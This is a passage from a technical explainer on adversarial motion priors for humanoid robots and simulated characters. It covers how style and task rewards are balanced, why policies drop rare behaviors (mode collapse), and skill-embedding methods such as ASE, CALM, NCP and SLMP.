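The experiment does not isolate the effect of the style weight, because the teacher also supplied examples of movement that suited the robot. A lack of fast footage probably does not fully explain the clips-only result, since the fastest clip reached 4.4 m/s. The clips-only policy used little energy, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that human motion is inherently efficient. However, it also followed its speed commands worst, so it may have used less energy only because it moved more slowly. They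 do not report energy use at matched speeds.

The trade-off was easier to see when Ma and colleagues combined a teacher that walked normally with clips of a person limping. A faithful limp departs from the movements that let the teacher follow commands well, so giving the limp more weight made the robot track commands less accurately. They adjusted the two discriminator weights to find a compromise, and the H1 reproduced the limp outside the simulator. In another test, the robot ran outdoors at up to 3 m/s.

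### Adjusting the weights

Developers usually find the weights by trial and error. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies AMP to tool use, sets the balance between style and task by hand before training. Ma and colleagues do the same and list it as a limitation.

*T-GMP* (2026), which combines four groups of rewards for humanoid walking, reports that adding a style reward makes policies much less sensitive to the reward weights. That is plausible for the many hand-written terms, since the discriminator now discourages some of the same behavior. Designers still have to choose how to weight the style reward against the task reward.

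The balance can also be changed during training. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) gives its task rewards adjustable coefficients so that their importance can change as the robot learns. In principle, a policy could first learn to balance and follow commands and then improve its style, or the other way around. The final weights need the most care. If a schedule raised the task weight from 0.5 to 0.85 in the first example, the odd gait would score higher than the natural one, and further training could undo a natural gait that the policy had already learned.

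*DAMP* lists "dynamic reward interpolation" as part of its method for walking over difficult terrain. Its robot, the Noetix N2, is 1.2 m tall, weighs 33 kg and has no camera or other sensor for seeing the ground ahead. During training, the terrain became harder whenever the robot covered more than half the target distance, and easier when it did not. The table shows the average difficulty level that policies reached.

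| Terrain | With AMP | Without AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 5.76 | 4.74 |
| Slopes | 5.84 | 4.89 |
| Scattered obstacles | 5.89 | 4.32 |

Here the style reward improved task performance. Without it, the robot moved asymmetrically, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together on the hardest terrain. Training without it was slower and more sensitive to the choice of weights. In such a case, imitating people leads the policy to a better solution than it would find by itself, so style and task do not compete.

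These results support AMP, but they do not show that changing the weights helps. *DAMP* writes the reward as $\alpha r_{\text{task}}+\beta r_{\text{style}}$ and gives neither a schedule for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ nor a comparison with fixed values. Developers should also be careful with its formula for the style reward:

$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\tfrac{1}{4}D\right)$$

The discriminator in *DAMP* learns to score reference motion at 0.5 and the policy's motion at −0.5, so this formula would reward less realistic movement more. The formula is probably a misprint of AMP's, which squares the distance between the score and its target.

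Wen, Li and He (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replace the fixed balance with a requirement. Their method makes style as good as possible while keeping task performance close to the best achievable. One can write such a requirement as

$$\max_\pi\ J^S(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^G(\pi)\ge\kappa\,J^G_{\text{best}}$$

where $J^S$ and $J^G$ are the total style and task rewards and $\kappa$ is the share of the best task performance that the developer insists on. A number called a Lagrange multiplier acts as the task weight. It rises when the policy falls short of the requirement and drops again when the policy has performance to spare.

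In the first example, the best task reward is 0.95. If the developer requires at least 80% of that, the minimum is 0.76. The natural gait earns 0.8, so it qualifies and wins on style. At 90%, the minimum is 0.855, and the policy has to find a gait between the two or use the odd one. The developer still has to choose the percentage, but its meaning is clear before training starts.

This protects the task from the style reward. To guard against unnatural movement, a developer might instead prefer a minimum style reward, which would be closer to a prohibition. This minimum is hard to set with AMP because the discriminator keeps learning, so the same movement can earn a style reward of 0.6 early in training and 0.3 later.

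### Whether a robot should move like a person

All of this assumes that resemblance to people is worth the trade-offs, which some roboticists doubt. In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that human motion "is not a robot-native prior", because it may not fit a robot's proportions, motor limits or most energy-efficient movements. Their method uses no human clips. It starts from a policy that can already walk, runs that policy at several internal rhythms, and learns to blend and correct the results until the robot can jog and run. They used it on five different robot bodies and report better gaits than those of baselines that imitate people.

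Popular Science makes the same objection for a general audience. At the CES 2026 trade show, Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas bent its wrists backward and turned its torso through 180 degrees, which no person can do. Park Hae-won, who leads a robotics laboratory at the Korean university KAIST, told the magazine that nature is "one reference point" and a source of ideas, but that engineers should not copy it directly. He pointed out that a robot that has to move fast may do better with wheels than with the legs of a cheetah.

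Peng and colleagues argue that natural motion implicitly contains information about safety and energy efficiency that is hard to write down as a reward. Ma and colleagues add that stiff, mechanical movement makes a robot less useful in places designed for people.

The G1 experiment partly supports both sides on energy. With AMP the robot walked more upright, swung its arms more naturally and used less energy. It also began to push off with its ankles late in each step, as people do. But the ankles supplied only about 11% of the positive work done by the ankles, knees and hips, compared with 40% to 50% in human walking, while the hips supplied about 72%. The robot looked more like a person but did not distribute the effort as a person does, and a gait planned around its own motors might use even less energy.

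Limiting energy use directly may also save more energy than imitation does. *ECO* (2026) makes energy use an explicit constraint in training instead of one weighted term among many. On the real humanoid Bruce, its policy used about 2.3 times less energy than a standard PPO policy. The robots and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison with AMP's savings on the G1, but this alternative is worth testing first if efficiency is the only reason for wanting human motion.

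The evidence on safety is thinner. The N2 without AMP knocked its ankles together, and the A1 without a style reward moved too violently to run on the real robot. Both results show that human or animal motion is safer than what a loosely specified reward produces. Neither result compares human or animal motion with movement carefully designed for the robot's own body.

However, AMP does not require human clips. *StyleLoco* used a robot policy as the teacher, and a physical model of the robot can also generate reference motions for a discriminator. Where human clips are the best data available, a moderate style weight lets the robot depart from them when that is useful. A robot with a torso like Atlas's would lose style reward for turning it halfway around, but could still do so when the turn saved enough time.

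## Mode collapse and how to keep the full range of motion

Even with well-chosen weights, a policy can complete its task and look natural at every instant while using only a few of the behaviors in its training recordings. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term from image generation, where a generator trained on many kinds of pictures may produce only a few kinds.

AMP is vulnerable to mode collapse because its discriminator takes only two consecutive states as input. If the recordings contain walking, jogging and running but the character only walks, each transition still looks like part of a walking clip, and no single transition can show that the other gaits are missing. The only evidence is that walking makes up a larger share of the policy's movement than of the recordings.

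Peng and colleagues acknowledge in the AMP paper that a policy trained on a large and varied dataset is prone to imitating only a small subset of the behaviors, and may ignore others that would suit the task better. They give no figures for how often this happens. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) still list mode collapse as AMP's main weakness, though they are promoting an alternative. Li and colleagues' survey describes a policy that settles on a narrow set of movements that reliably fool the discriminator.

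Whether this counts as gaming depends on why the developer included the recordings. A robot that only has to walk around a warehouse loses nothing by ignoring clips of jumping. But if the developer included clips of running so that the robot would run when it had to hurry, a policy that only walks earns nearly all of the style reward without learning to run.

### What it costs to drop a behavior

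The formula for the best possible discriminator shows how weak the incentive can be. The style reward for a transition is $1-q^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the transition came from the policy in an equal mix of recorded and policy transitions. Suppose the recordings are half walking and half running, and the policy only walks, exactly as the clips show. Every walking transition is then twice as common in the policy's movement as in the recordings:

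$$q=\frac{1}{0.5+1}=0.667,\qquad r^S=1-0.667^2=0.556$$

A policy that matched both behaviors would earn 0.75, so dropping running costs 0.194 per step.

Now suppose that the recordings are 95% walking and 5% running. For a policy that only walks, $q$ is $1/1.95$, or 0.513, and the style reward is 0.737. Dropping running now costs just 0.013 per step. More generally, a policy that reproduces a share $c$ of the recordings perfectly and ignores the rest earns

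$$r^S=1-\frac{1}{(1+c)^2}$$

| Share of the recordings reproduced | Style reward per step | Loss compared with a full match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.750 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.737 | 0.013 |
| 90% | 0.723 | 0.027 |
| 75% | 0.673 | 0.077 |
| 50% | 0.556 | 0.194 |
| 25% | 0.360 | 0.390 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.657 |

The style reward therefore protects common behaviors much better than rare ones. This is a problem for robots because some of the most important behaviors, such as catching a stumble, may take up only a few seconds of footage.

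The task reward can easily outweigh such a small loss. With equal weights, a policy that gained more than 0.013 per step on the task by never running would earn more total reward. A developer would probably not notice the loss either, since an average style reward of 0.737 looks like ordinary variation around 0.75. The cross-entropy version has the same weakness, since its average reward falls only from 0.693 to 0.668.

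A simple remedy is to sample rare clips more often when training the discriminator. If running made up half of the reference transitions in each update, dropping it would again lower the style reward by 0.194. But someone has to sort the clips into groups first, and the policy would then get the full style reward only by running half the time, even if the task seldom required it.

### Why the policy may never find the missing behavior

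In principle, AMP corrects mode collapse by itself. If the policy never runs, $q$ is zero for every running transition, so the style reward would be 1 for running, compared with 0.556 for walking. With cross-entropy the difference is larger, because the reward for a missing behavior can rise to whatever cap the developer sets.

But PPO learns only from movements the policy has tried. The policy has to produce something close to running before it can be rewarded for it, and the clumsy intermediate movements may resemble neither running nor its current behavior.

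Consider an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.99. Walking at 0.556 per step is worth a total of 55.6. Suppose that learning to switch to running means spending 30 steps on movements that earn nothing, followed by running at a reward of 1:

$$0.99^{30}\cdot\frac{1}{1-0.99}\approx 74.0$$

If a failed switch ends in a fall and earns no reward, attempting a switch is worthwhile only when the policy succeeds more than 75% of the time. When running makes up 5% of the recordings, walking is worth 73.7, and the required success rate rises to 99.6%. A policy that has never run will succeed far less often than either threshold requires.

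Reference state initialization makes discovery easier, because some episodes begin in the middle of a run. But if the program picks starting poses in proportion to the footage, only 5% of episodes start that way, and the policy may learn to slow down to a walk. Peng and colleagues started episodes from all the clips and still reported mode collapse, so the technique is not a complete solution.

### Tasks that need every behavior

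A character can earn less task reward if it leaves out a behavior, as when AMP's character had to match speeds that it could not reach by walking. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect on an obstacle course, where a character trained with 22 seconds of running, leaping and rolling clips learned to leap over gaps and roll under low barriers. Its average task return was only 0.27 out of 1, so using the full range of behaviors does not guarantee good performance.

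This approach preserves only the behaviors that the task requires. If the recordings show five styles of walking at the same speed, a policy rewarded for speed can still drop four of them.

### A separate discriminator for each behavior

Developers can also label the recordings by behavior. According to Li and colleagues, several methods, including Multi-AMP (Vollenweider and colleagues, 2023), give the label to both the policy and the discriminator. Mode collapse can then occur only within a labeled class. For example, a policy told to run might still learn only one way of running, but it would lose reward if it walked instead.

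The same formula shows why labels help. Suppose one discriminator covers walking and another covers running, and the program commands each behavior half the time. If the policy always walks, the running discriminator gives it no reward, because its references contain no walking. The average style reward falls from 0.75 to 0.375, no matter how little running footage there is. Even if the program commands running only 5% of the time, always walking lowers the average reward by 0.038 per step, about three times the reduction with a single discriminator.

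This works only if the policy cannot choose which discriminator scores it. Otherwise it could always choose walking.

To train humanoids to avoid thrown balls, *Humanoid Dodgeball* uses four discriminators, one each for dodging left, right, forward and backward. The reference data are 90 clips of human motion, sorted by direction, with several styles for each, such as staying upright or ducking. At every step, the program predicts how close the ball will come and calculates which way the robot's pelvis should move to avoid it. It then uses the discriminator for the nearest of the four directions. When no ball is approaching, it picks a discriminator at random.

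To test this design, the researchers trained another policy with a single discriminator for all the clips. It rarely dodged forward, avoided fewer balls and fell more often. Both policies had the same hand-written reward for moving in the right direction, so the comparison is fairly direct evidence that separate discriminators preserved the forward dodge.

The full system also did better than PAC-MAN, another AMP-based dodging method, which the researchers retrained on the same clips. PAC-MAN's policy mostly dodged backward. The table shows results for a simulated Unitree G1 when the ball would take 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to arrive.

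| | Four discriminators | PAC-MAN |
|---|---|---|
| Balls avoided without falling | 95.1% | 79.2% |
| Average motor power | 508 W | 313 W |
| Time to recover a stable stance | 1.12 s | 0.24 s |

PAC-MAN also uses different task rewards, so the number of discriminators cannot explain the whole difference. The comparison also shows that more varied movement can require more energy and a longer recovery time. On a physical EngineAI PM01 humanoid, the four-discriminator policy dodged 22 of 30 balls.

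*Humanoid Dodgeball* measured variety by the direction the robot moved. A policy that always ducked, or never did, could still have scored well on this measure, so the experiment does not show whether the policy kept the different styles within each direction.

### Choosing the discriminator by body tilt

The state of a humanoid's body makes it easy to tell whether the robot should be walking or getting up from the floor, so a program can choose between the two without a command. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* uses two discriminators for this. If the robot's body tilts beyond a threshold, a recovery discriminator scores its movement. Otherwise, a locomotion discriminator scores it, and the commanded speed determines how much the movement should resemble walking or running.

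The method needs only three clips, one for each behavior. The program switches between discriminators only during training, and the finished policy is a single network. A physical G1 running this policy got up from both its front and its back, then walked and ran.

The researchers did not train a comparison policy with a single discriminator, so the experiment does not show that the second discriminator was necessary. Peng and colleagues had already used one discriminator to train a simulated character to walk and get up. *Humanoid Dodgeball* therefore provides stronger evidence for separate discriminators.

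Developers who reuse the threshold should check it first. The paper describes it as a tilt of about 37°, but its formula selects the recovery discriminator when

$$|g_z+1|>0.6$$

Here $g_z$ is the vertical component of gravity in the robot's frame, which is −1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it lies flat. At a tilt of $\theta$, $g_z$ equals $-\cos\theta$, so the formula gives a threshold of about 66°. The sine of 37° is 0.6, which may explain the mistake. The difference matters because a robot getting up passes through the angles between the two thresholds, where each would select a different discriminator.

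A policy also partly controls the robot's tilt, so it could keep the robot on the ground to keep the recovery discriminator active. The task reward in this system penalizes falling, which should discourage that.

### Learning which recordings suit the situation

Both labels and thresholds require someone to decide in advance which behaviors matter and when. Mo and colleagues designed Context-Aware Motion Priors (CMP) to learn this during training. CMP changes how much each recording counts according to the context, which is the information that describes the current task, such as where the target is relative to the character. It works as follows:

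1. The program finds moments with a positive advantage, when the rewards were better than predicted. It treats the context and the character's movement at each of these moments as a good match.
2. Two small networks convert contexts and ten-frame pieces of motion into lists of 128 numbers. Training makes the lists more similar for good matches than for contexts and motions from different moments.
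3. A second training loss makes contexts more similar to recorded motion than to the policy's own motion. This keeps the comparison tied to behaviors that the recordings contain.
4. For each context $c$, the program gives every reference motion $x$ a weight based on their similarity $R(c,x)$:

$$w(c,x)=\frac{e^{\alpha R(c,x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[e^{\alpha R(c,x')}\right]}$$

5. An additional network, called an adapter, learns from the weighted recordings how to correct the ordinary discriminator's score for the current context. The corrected score determines the style reward.

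The weights average 1 over all the recordings, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly they favor the closest matches. If running makes up 5% of the recordings but has a weight of 10 when the target is far away, it counts as half of the reference data for distant targets. By the earlier least-squares calculation, a policy that walked toward every distant target would then lose 0.194 per step instead of 0.013.

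Mo and colleagues compared CMP with ordinary AMP on five simulated tasks:

- moving to a target location
- steering, which means following a commanded direction and speed while facing a set way
- following a fixed path on schedule, with the next 1.5 seconds of the route as input
- dodging balls thrown at the torso at 12 to 15 m/s
- dribbling a ball in a commanded direction and at a commanded speed

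Both methods used the locomotion clips from the original AMP work for every task. The table gives the average task return over three training runs and the number of training steps needed to reach 80% of AMP's final return.

| Task | Return, AMP | Return, CMP | Steps, AMP | Steps, CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target location | 408 | 467 | 650 million | 240 million |
| Steering | 299 | 480 | 120 million | 120 million |
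| Path following | 184 | 302 | 680 million | 270 million |
| Dodging | 424 | 458 | 760 million | 560 million |
| Dribbling | 319 | 456 | 520 million | 280 million |

CMP also had higher returns on all five tasks with a simulated G1. The improvement ranged from 7% for dodging, where CMP's results varied widely between runs, to 59% for dribbling.

On the target task, the learned weights changed sensibly during training. At first, CMP favored walking clips in every context, probably because the character was still learning to balance. By the end, it favored walking for a nearby target in front of the character, fast running for a distant one, and running with changes of direction for targets to the side or behind.

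In another experiment, Mo and colleagues tested what happens when one behavior dominates the recordings. They repeated every walking clip up to 100 times, left the other clips unchanged, and then trained new policies on the target task.

| Copies of each walking clip | Return, AMP | Return, CMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 467 |
| 2 | 395 | 461 |
| 5 | 382 | 462 |
| 20 | 361 | 458 |
| 100 | 361 | 454 |

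AMP's return fell by 11.5%, while CMP's fell by 2.8%. The dataset still contained every clip, so AMP did worse only because the other behaviors had become rarer. AMP's decline stopped at 20 copies, which fits the formula for the best discriminator. Once a behavior is very rare, ignoring it carries almost no penalty, and making it rarer changes little.

However, these returns measure task performance, not how many behaviors the character used. Mo and colleagues leave a direct evaluation of motion quality to future work. That evaluation matters because an adapter that tolerated odd movement could also raise the task return. Before relying on CMP to guard against unnatural movement, a developer would need to check that the characters still move like the recordings.

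It is also unclear how much the weights themselves contribute. In one variant, the adapter received the context but every recording had the same weight. Another variant shuffled the weights among the recordings so that they no longer matched the context.

| Method | Dribbling return | Dodging return |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | 319 | 424 |
| Adapter with equal weights | 441 | 430 |
| Adapter with shuffled weights | 453 | 434 |
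| Full CMP | 456 | 458 |

For dribbling, almost all of the improvement came from adding an adapter with access to task information. The correct weights mainly made learning faster. They seem to have mattered more for dodging, but the returns of both variants varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain.

CMP does not fully solve the problem of discovery either. It learns which motions suit a context partly from the policy's successes, so it gets no such evidence for running if the policy never tries to run. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that too little exploration can skew the weights, and that CMP cannot supply behaviors missing from the recordings.

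Some methods instead build variety into the policy. Adversarial skill embeddings (ASE), for example, give the policy a learned code for selecting skills. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes ASE as an extension of AMP that reduces mode collapse.

### Whether a gradient penalty prevents mode collapse

Some researchers present the gradient penalty as a remedy for mode collapse. *RoboStriker*, which trains humanoids to box, adds the penalty because "discriminators often suffer from mode collapse" and cites AMP as a precedent.

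Peng and colleagues introduced the penalty to stabilize training, not to preserve variety. They still report mode collapse in experiments that used it, so it does not reliably prevent the problem.

The worked example supports the same conclusion. It assumes stable training and the best possible discriminator, yet a policy loses only 0.013 per step by dropping a behavior that makes up 5% of the recordings. Steadier training may bring a real discriminator closer to the best one, but even then the penalty for dropping a rare behavior would be small.

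The penalty might still help indirectly. It keeps the discriminator's score flat around each recorded transition, so a missing behavior's high score may extend to similar movements. A clumsy attempt at running could then earn some reward, making running easier to discover. The penalty may also keep the policy from switching from one behavior to another whenever the discriminator changes.

The available experiments do not test whether the gradient penalty prevents mode collapse. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty, they trained each policy on a single clip, so there was no second behavior to lose. *RoboStriker* removed the whole motion prior instead of just the penalty, and the share of punches that landed fell from 69% to 49%. That supports using AMP for boxing but does not show whether the penalty kept the robot from relying on one kind of punch. The loss function in *Humanoid Dodgeball*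 has no gradient penalty, so adding one might have improved the results with a single discriminator.

The test with repeated walking clips may come closer to testing the gradient penalty. Mo and colleagues based their training on MimicKit, and Zou and colleagues report that MimicKit's version of AMP includes the penalty. AMP became worse at the task as walking came to dominate the data, so if Mo and colleagues kept the penalty, it did not prevent the decline. A proper test would be to train policies on several behaviors with and without the penalty and compare how much time each policy spends on each behavior.

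## Reusing adversarial skill embeddings on new tasks

AMP trains a policy and a discriminator from scratch for every task, so a character that has learned to walk for one task must learn to walk again for the next. *ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) separates learning to move from learning a task. During pretraining, a low-level policy learns many skills from a motion dataset without any task. A list of 64 numbers, called a latent, determines which skill it performs. For each new task, developers then train a high-level policy that outputs latents, while the low-level policy stays fixed.

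AMP discourages unnatural movement only through the reward, so its policy can still output any joint command. In ASE, the high-level policy can only choose among skills that the low-level policy has already learned, though it can still game the reward through how it chooses them.

### Pretraining with a discriminator and an encoder

The low-level policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ receives the state $s$ and a latent $z$. Its pretraining objective has two parts:

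$$\max_\pi\ -D_{JS}\big(d^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d^{M}(s,s')\big)+\beta\,I(s,s';z\,|\,\pi)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ measures how far the distribution of the policy's transitions is from that of the dataset's transitions. The mutual information $I$ measures how much a transition reveals about the latent that produced it. The weight $\beta$ is 0.5.

Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly. A discriminator with the cross-entropy loss and a gradient penalty stands in for the divergence. For the mutual information, Peng and colleagues use the identity

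$$I(s,s';z)=H(z)-H(z\,|\,s,s')$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The program draws latents from a fixed distribution, so $H(z)$ is constant, and the policy can increase the mutual information only by making the latent easier to infer from its motion. A network called the encoder, $q$, learns to make that inference. The reward at each step is

$$r_t=-\log\big(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1})\big)+\beta\log q(z_t\,|\,s_t,s_{t+1})$$

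Each latent is a vector of length 1, and the encoder predicts its direction. With the settings in the paper, the encoder's part of the reward is half the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true latents, plus a constant. A perfect prediction therefore adds 0.5 more reward per step than one unrelated to the latent. By comparison, dropping a behavior that makes up 5% of the recordings reduces the discriminator's reward by only about 0.025, so the encoder's reward encourages varied movement much more strongly.

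However, the encoder's reward favors movements that are easy to tell apart, even if they aren't different behaviors. A character could stand in place and hold its arms slightly differently for each latent. The encoder might recover the latents from the arm positions, and only the discriminator would then push the policy to do more than stand.

### Teaching the policy to switch skills

A policy that keeps one latent for a whole episode may learn to ignore any later change. Peng and colleagues therefore changed the latent during each ten-second episode, holding each one for between 1 and 150 steps. They also added a diversity term to the training loss:

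$$0.01\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,z_1),\pi(\cdot|s,z_2)\big)}{0.5\,(1-z_1^{T}z_2)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The numerator measures how much the policy's action distributions differ for two latents in the same state. The denominator is the distance between the latents, which ranges from 0 for identical latents to 1 for opposite ones. The loss is lowest when the numerator and denominator are equal, so the policy's actions should differ more as the latents get further apart.

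In 10% of episodes, the character started in a random fallen position. It learned to get up, although no clip showed this. Peng and colleagues then pushed the character with forces of 500 to 1,000 newtons. It recovered from every fall in 500 trials, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 4.1 seconds at most. Some recoveries used unnaturally energetic spins and flips, and Peng and colleagues suggest adding clips of people getting up.

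The dataset contained 187 clips, totaling about 30 minutes, of everyday locomotion and a gladiator with a sword and shield. Pretraining used more than 10 billion samples, or about ten years of simulated time, and took about ten days on one graphics processor. That is at least 33 times as many samples as the original AMP policies needed for a single task. A graphics processor generates samples much faster, but pretraining still makes more sense for a developer with many tasks than for one with a single task. Peng's MimicKit library includes an implementation of ASE.

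To check for mode collapse, Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 movements from random latents and matched each to the most similar clip in the dataset. The full method covered the clips fairly evenly. Without the encoder reward and the diversity term, a large share of the movements matched a single clip of idle standing. When the latent changed partway through a movement, the full method produced about 10% of all possible transitions between clips, far more than the reduced versions did. They report that the policy still could not capture the dataset's full variety.

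### Five tasks with the same skills

The high-level policy chooses a latent six times per second, and the low-level policy acts on it for five steps. At first, the high-level policy outputs small random vectors centered on zero, which the program scales to length 1. These vectors point in all directions, so the character tries a wide range of skills. As training shifts the center away from zero, the choice narrows to skills that help with the task.

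Peng and colleagues trained a separate high-level policy for each of these tasks:

- Reach: hold the tip of the sword at a target within a meter of the pelvis.
- Speed: move in a given direction at up to 7 m/s.
- Steering: move in one direction at 1.5 m/s while facing another.
- Location: go to a target position.
- Strike: knock over an object with the sword without touching it with the body.

The table shows the average task return on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies trained from scratch used only the task reward, with no pretrained skills.

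| Task | From scratch | ASE | ASE without diversity term | ASE without encoder reward | ASE without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Speed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Steering | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Location | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Strike | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The encoder reward mattered on every task, especially those that needed precision or a combination of skills. The diversity term had little effect on returns but increased the number of transitions between skills.

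Training from scratch gave the highest return on four of the five tasks, but the policies often moved unnaturally. In the location and strike tasks, for example, the character propelled itself toward the target with energetic, erratic movements. Pretrained skills prevented this but lowered the return on those four tasks, by amounts ranging from 0.02 for speed to 0.22 for location. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.22 drop came from giving up bizarre movement and how much from useful skills missing from the repertoire. On the fifth task, reach, pretrained skills raised the return, and the sword tip stayed within 9 cm of the target on average.

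### How good skills can produce bad motion

Even if every skill looks natural by itself, the high-level policy can combine skills unnaturally. Peng and colleagues found that the policy sometimes changed the latent drastically from one decision to the next, so the character kept switching skills and its movement was jittery.

Pretraining does little to prepare the low-level policy for frequent changes of latent. If pretraining draws each latent's duration uniformly from 1 to 150 steps, only about 3% of latents last five steps or less, and the chance of five such latents in a row is about 4 in 100 million. A high-level policy can change the latent that often throughout a task.

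The high-level policy can also overuse skills that the low-level policy learned poorly. Suppose 1% of latents produce an odd lunge that earns no reward in pretraining. This lowers the average pretraining reward by only about 1%, so pretraining does little to correct it. If the lunge helps with a later task, the high-level policy can select it all the time. Drawing latents from a sphere doesn't prevent this, since the latents that produce the lunge are on the sphere too.

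The AMP experiments of 2021 had already shown a similar problem in an older type of latent-space model. A low-level controller first trained on 300 million samples to track AMP's reference clips. High-level controllers then learned each task from the task reward alone. The latent-space models learned the tasks faster than AMP, but their high-level controllers could send latents unlike those from pretraining, and the resulting movement sometimes differed from the recordings. AMP reduced this problem because its style reward scores the character's actual movement during the task, though the only evidence for this is again a video.

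*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) reports a newer experiment with a similar result, in which a simulated Unitree G1 learned to kick, dribble, trap the ball and move around the field. It measured the statistical distance between the distribution of the robot's motion features and that of each of two sets of human clips. AMP came closest to both sets, and ASE came second on one. This distance measures resemblance to people, so a policy could score well on it and still play poorly.

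### Keeping a style reward during task training

ASE addresses the jitter by reusing the discriminator from pretraining. The high-level policy's reward is

$$r_t=0.9\,r^G_t-0.1\log\big(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1})\big)$$

The discriminator stays fixed, so training on a new task requires no motion data. When the character was trained without the discriminator's style reward, it jittered and made unnecessary movements. Adding the reward made its movement smoother and its switches between skills more natural. Peng and colleagues show the difference in a video but do not measure it.

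The style reward adds only 0.07 per step to the total reward for a movement that the discriminator gives a 0.5 probability of being real. An odd movement with no style reward could make up the difference by earning an extra 0.08 in task reward. The style reward can therefore steer the high-level policy toward the smoother of two similarly effective options, but the low-level policy has to rule out most bizarre movement.

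If the discriminator is not retrained, its loopholes remain, but Peng and colleagues report that the low-level policy limits the character's movement enough to largely prevent the high-level policy from exploiting those loopholes. This is plausible because the high-level policy cannot search all possible joint movements for one that the discriminator wrongly accepts. But the protection depends on the quality of the low-level policy, which itself still produced occasional jitter and sudden jerks.

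Developers who use ASE do not always keep the style reward. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which applies ASE to moving and handling objects, omits it for simplicity. Without this reward, the high-level reward has no general penalty for rapid switching unless the developer adds one.

Holding each latent for several steps also reduces jitter, but it slows reactions. With six decisions per second, a character may wait up to 0.17 seconds before changing its skill. This delay could matter in *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games* (2026), which builds on ASE to train opponents that strike at targets and evade attacks.

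### Choosing a skill by example

ASE gives a developer no easy way to request a particular movement. Its latents have no labels, and Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) found in *CALM* that ASE's encoder learns only an imprecise mapping between motions and latents. The same latent does not reliably produce similar motions.

CALM, short for Conditional Adversarial Latent Models, derives the latents from the recordings:

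1. The program picks a two-second piece of motion, and an encoder converts it into a latent.
2. The low-level policy tries to produce similar motion from that latent.
3. The discriminator also receives the latent, so it compares the policy's transitions with that particular piece of motion instead of the whole dataset.

This works much like a separate discriminator for each behavior, but the clips don't need labels. Additional losses place overlapping pieces of motion close together on the sphere and spread out the latents.

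CALM also restricts the high-level policy. For example, when a developer asks for crouched walking, training keeps the high-level policy's latents close to the latent for that motion. The policy still controls the direction of travel but has less freedom to drift into an odd style. For longer sequences, the developer writes simple rules, such as crouch-walking to within a meter of a target, then kicking it, then celebrating. These rules need no further training, so no policy can learn to exploit the order of the skills.

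### A fixed set of codes

*Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the continuous sphere with a list of codes, 512 for a character with a sword and shield and 256 for a boxer. The method, NCP, first trains a policy to track the recordings. An encoder takes the next two frames of a clip, and NCP replaces the encoder's output with the nearest code on the list. The low-level policy has to reproduce the motion from that code and the current state.

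A second network, the prior, then learns how likely each code is in each state. By itself, it would mostly choose common movements such as walking. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained it further with a reward that falls as a movement becomes more frequent:

$$r(s)=\sqrt{\frac{N_k}{\hat N(s)}}$$

Here $\hat N(s)$ is the number of recent visits to the most similar frame in the recordings, and $N_k$ is a constant. A frame that the character visits 100 times as often as another gives a tenth of the reward. States that match no frame give no reward, so the character cannot gain any by inventing bizarre movements.

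For a new task, the high-level policy chooses codes and is penalized for departing from the prior. If it always picks a code with a 20% probability under the prior in the current state, the penalty is $\log 5$, or 1.6, times a weight. For a code with a probability of 0.1%, it is 6.9 times the weight. This penalty depends on the character's state, unlike a limit on how often the latent can change, so it can discourage starting a punch mid-fall while still allowing a quick dodge from a stable stance.

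In the strike task, removing the penalty raised the reward slightly but made the behavior less diverse. A developer who looked only at the reward would have removed the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues also compared NCP with the released ASE and CALM models, generating about a million frames of random movement with each method. Of the frames in the recordings, 94.6% had a sufficiently close match in NCP's output, compared with 77.1% for ASE and 69.6% for CALM. However, they describe CALM as more diverse than ASE based on the full distribution of match scores, so the order of those two may depend on the cutoff for a match.

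The comparison probably favors NCP, because the match score combines joint positions and root velocity, and NCP's tracking reward includes both. The test also checks only whether each recorded frame has a counterpart in the generated motion, so a character could match every recorded frame and still move unnaturally the rest of the time.

### Distilling a tracking controller

The Spherical Latent Motion Prior (SLMP), which Tan and colleagues introduced in March 2026, returns to a continuous spherical latent space. It is designed to avoid both ASE's mode collapse and the loss of detail that occurs when other methods compress motion. Tan and colleagues recorded a kickboxer and added about eight minutes of existing boxing clips, for a total of 502 clips lasting two hours.

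They first trained an expert controller to track these clips. An encoder then turned each tracking goal into a latent $z_1$, and a new low-level policy learned to copy the expert's action $a^*$ from it. This preserves detail but teaches the policy nothing about the rest of the sphere. Tan and colleagues therefore also gave the policy a random latent $z_2$ in the same state and compared its action $a_2$ with the expert's:

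$$L=w_c\,e^{-0.1\lVert z_2-z_1\rVert}\,\lVert a_2-a^*\rVert^2$$

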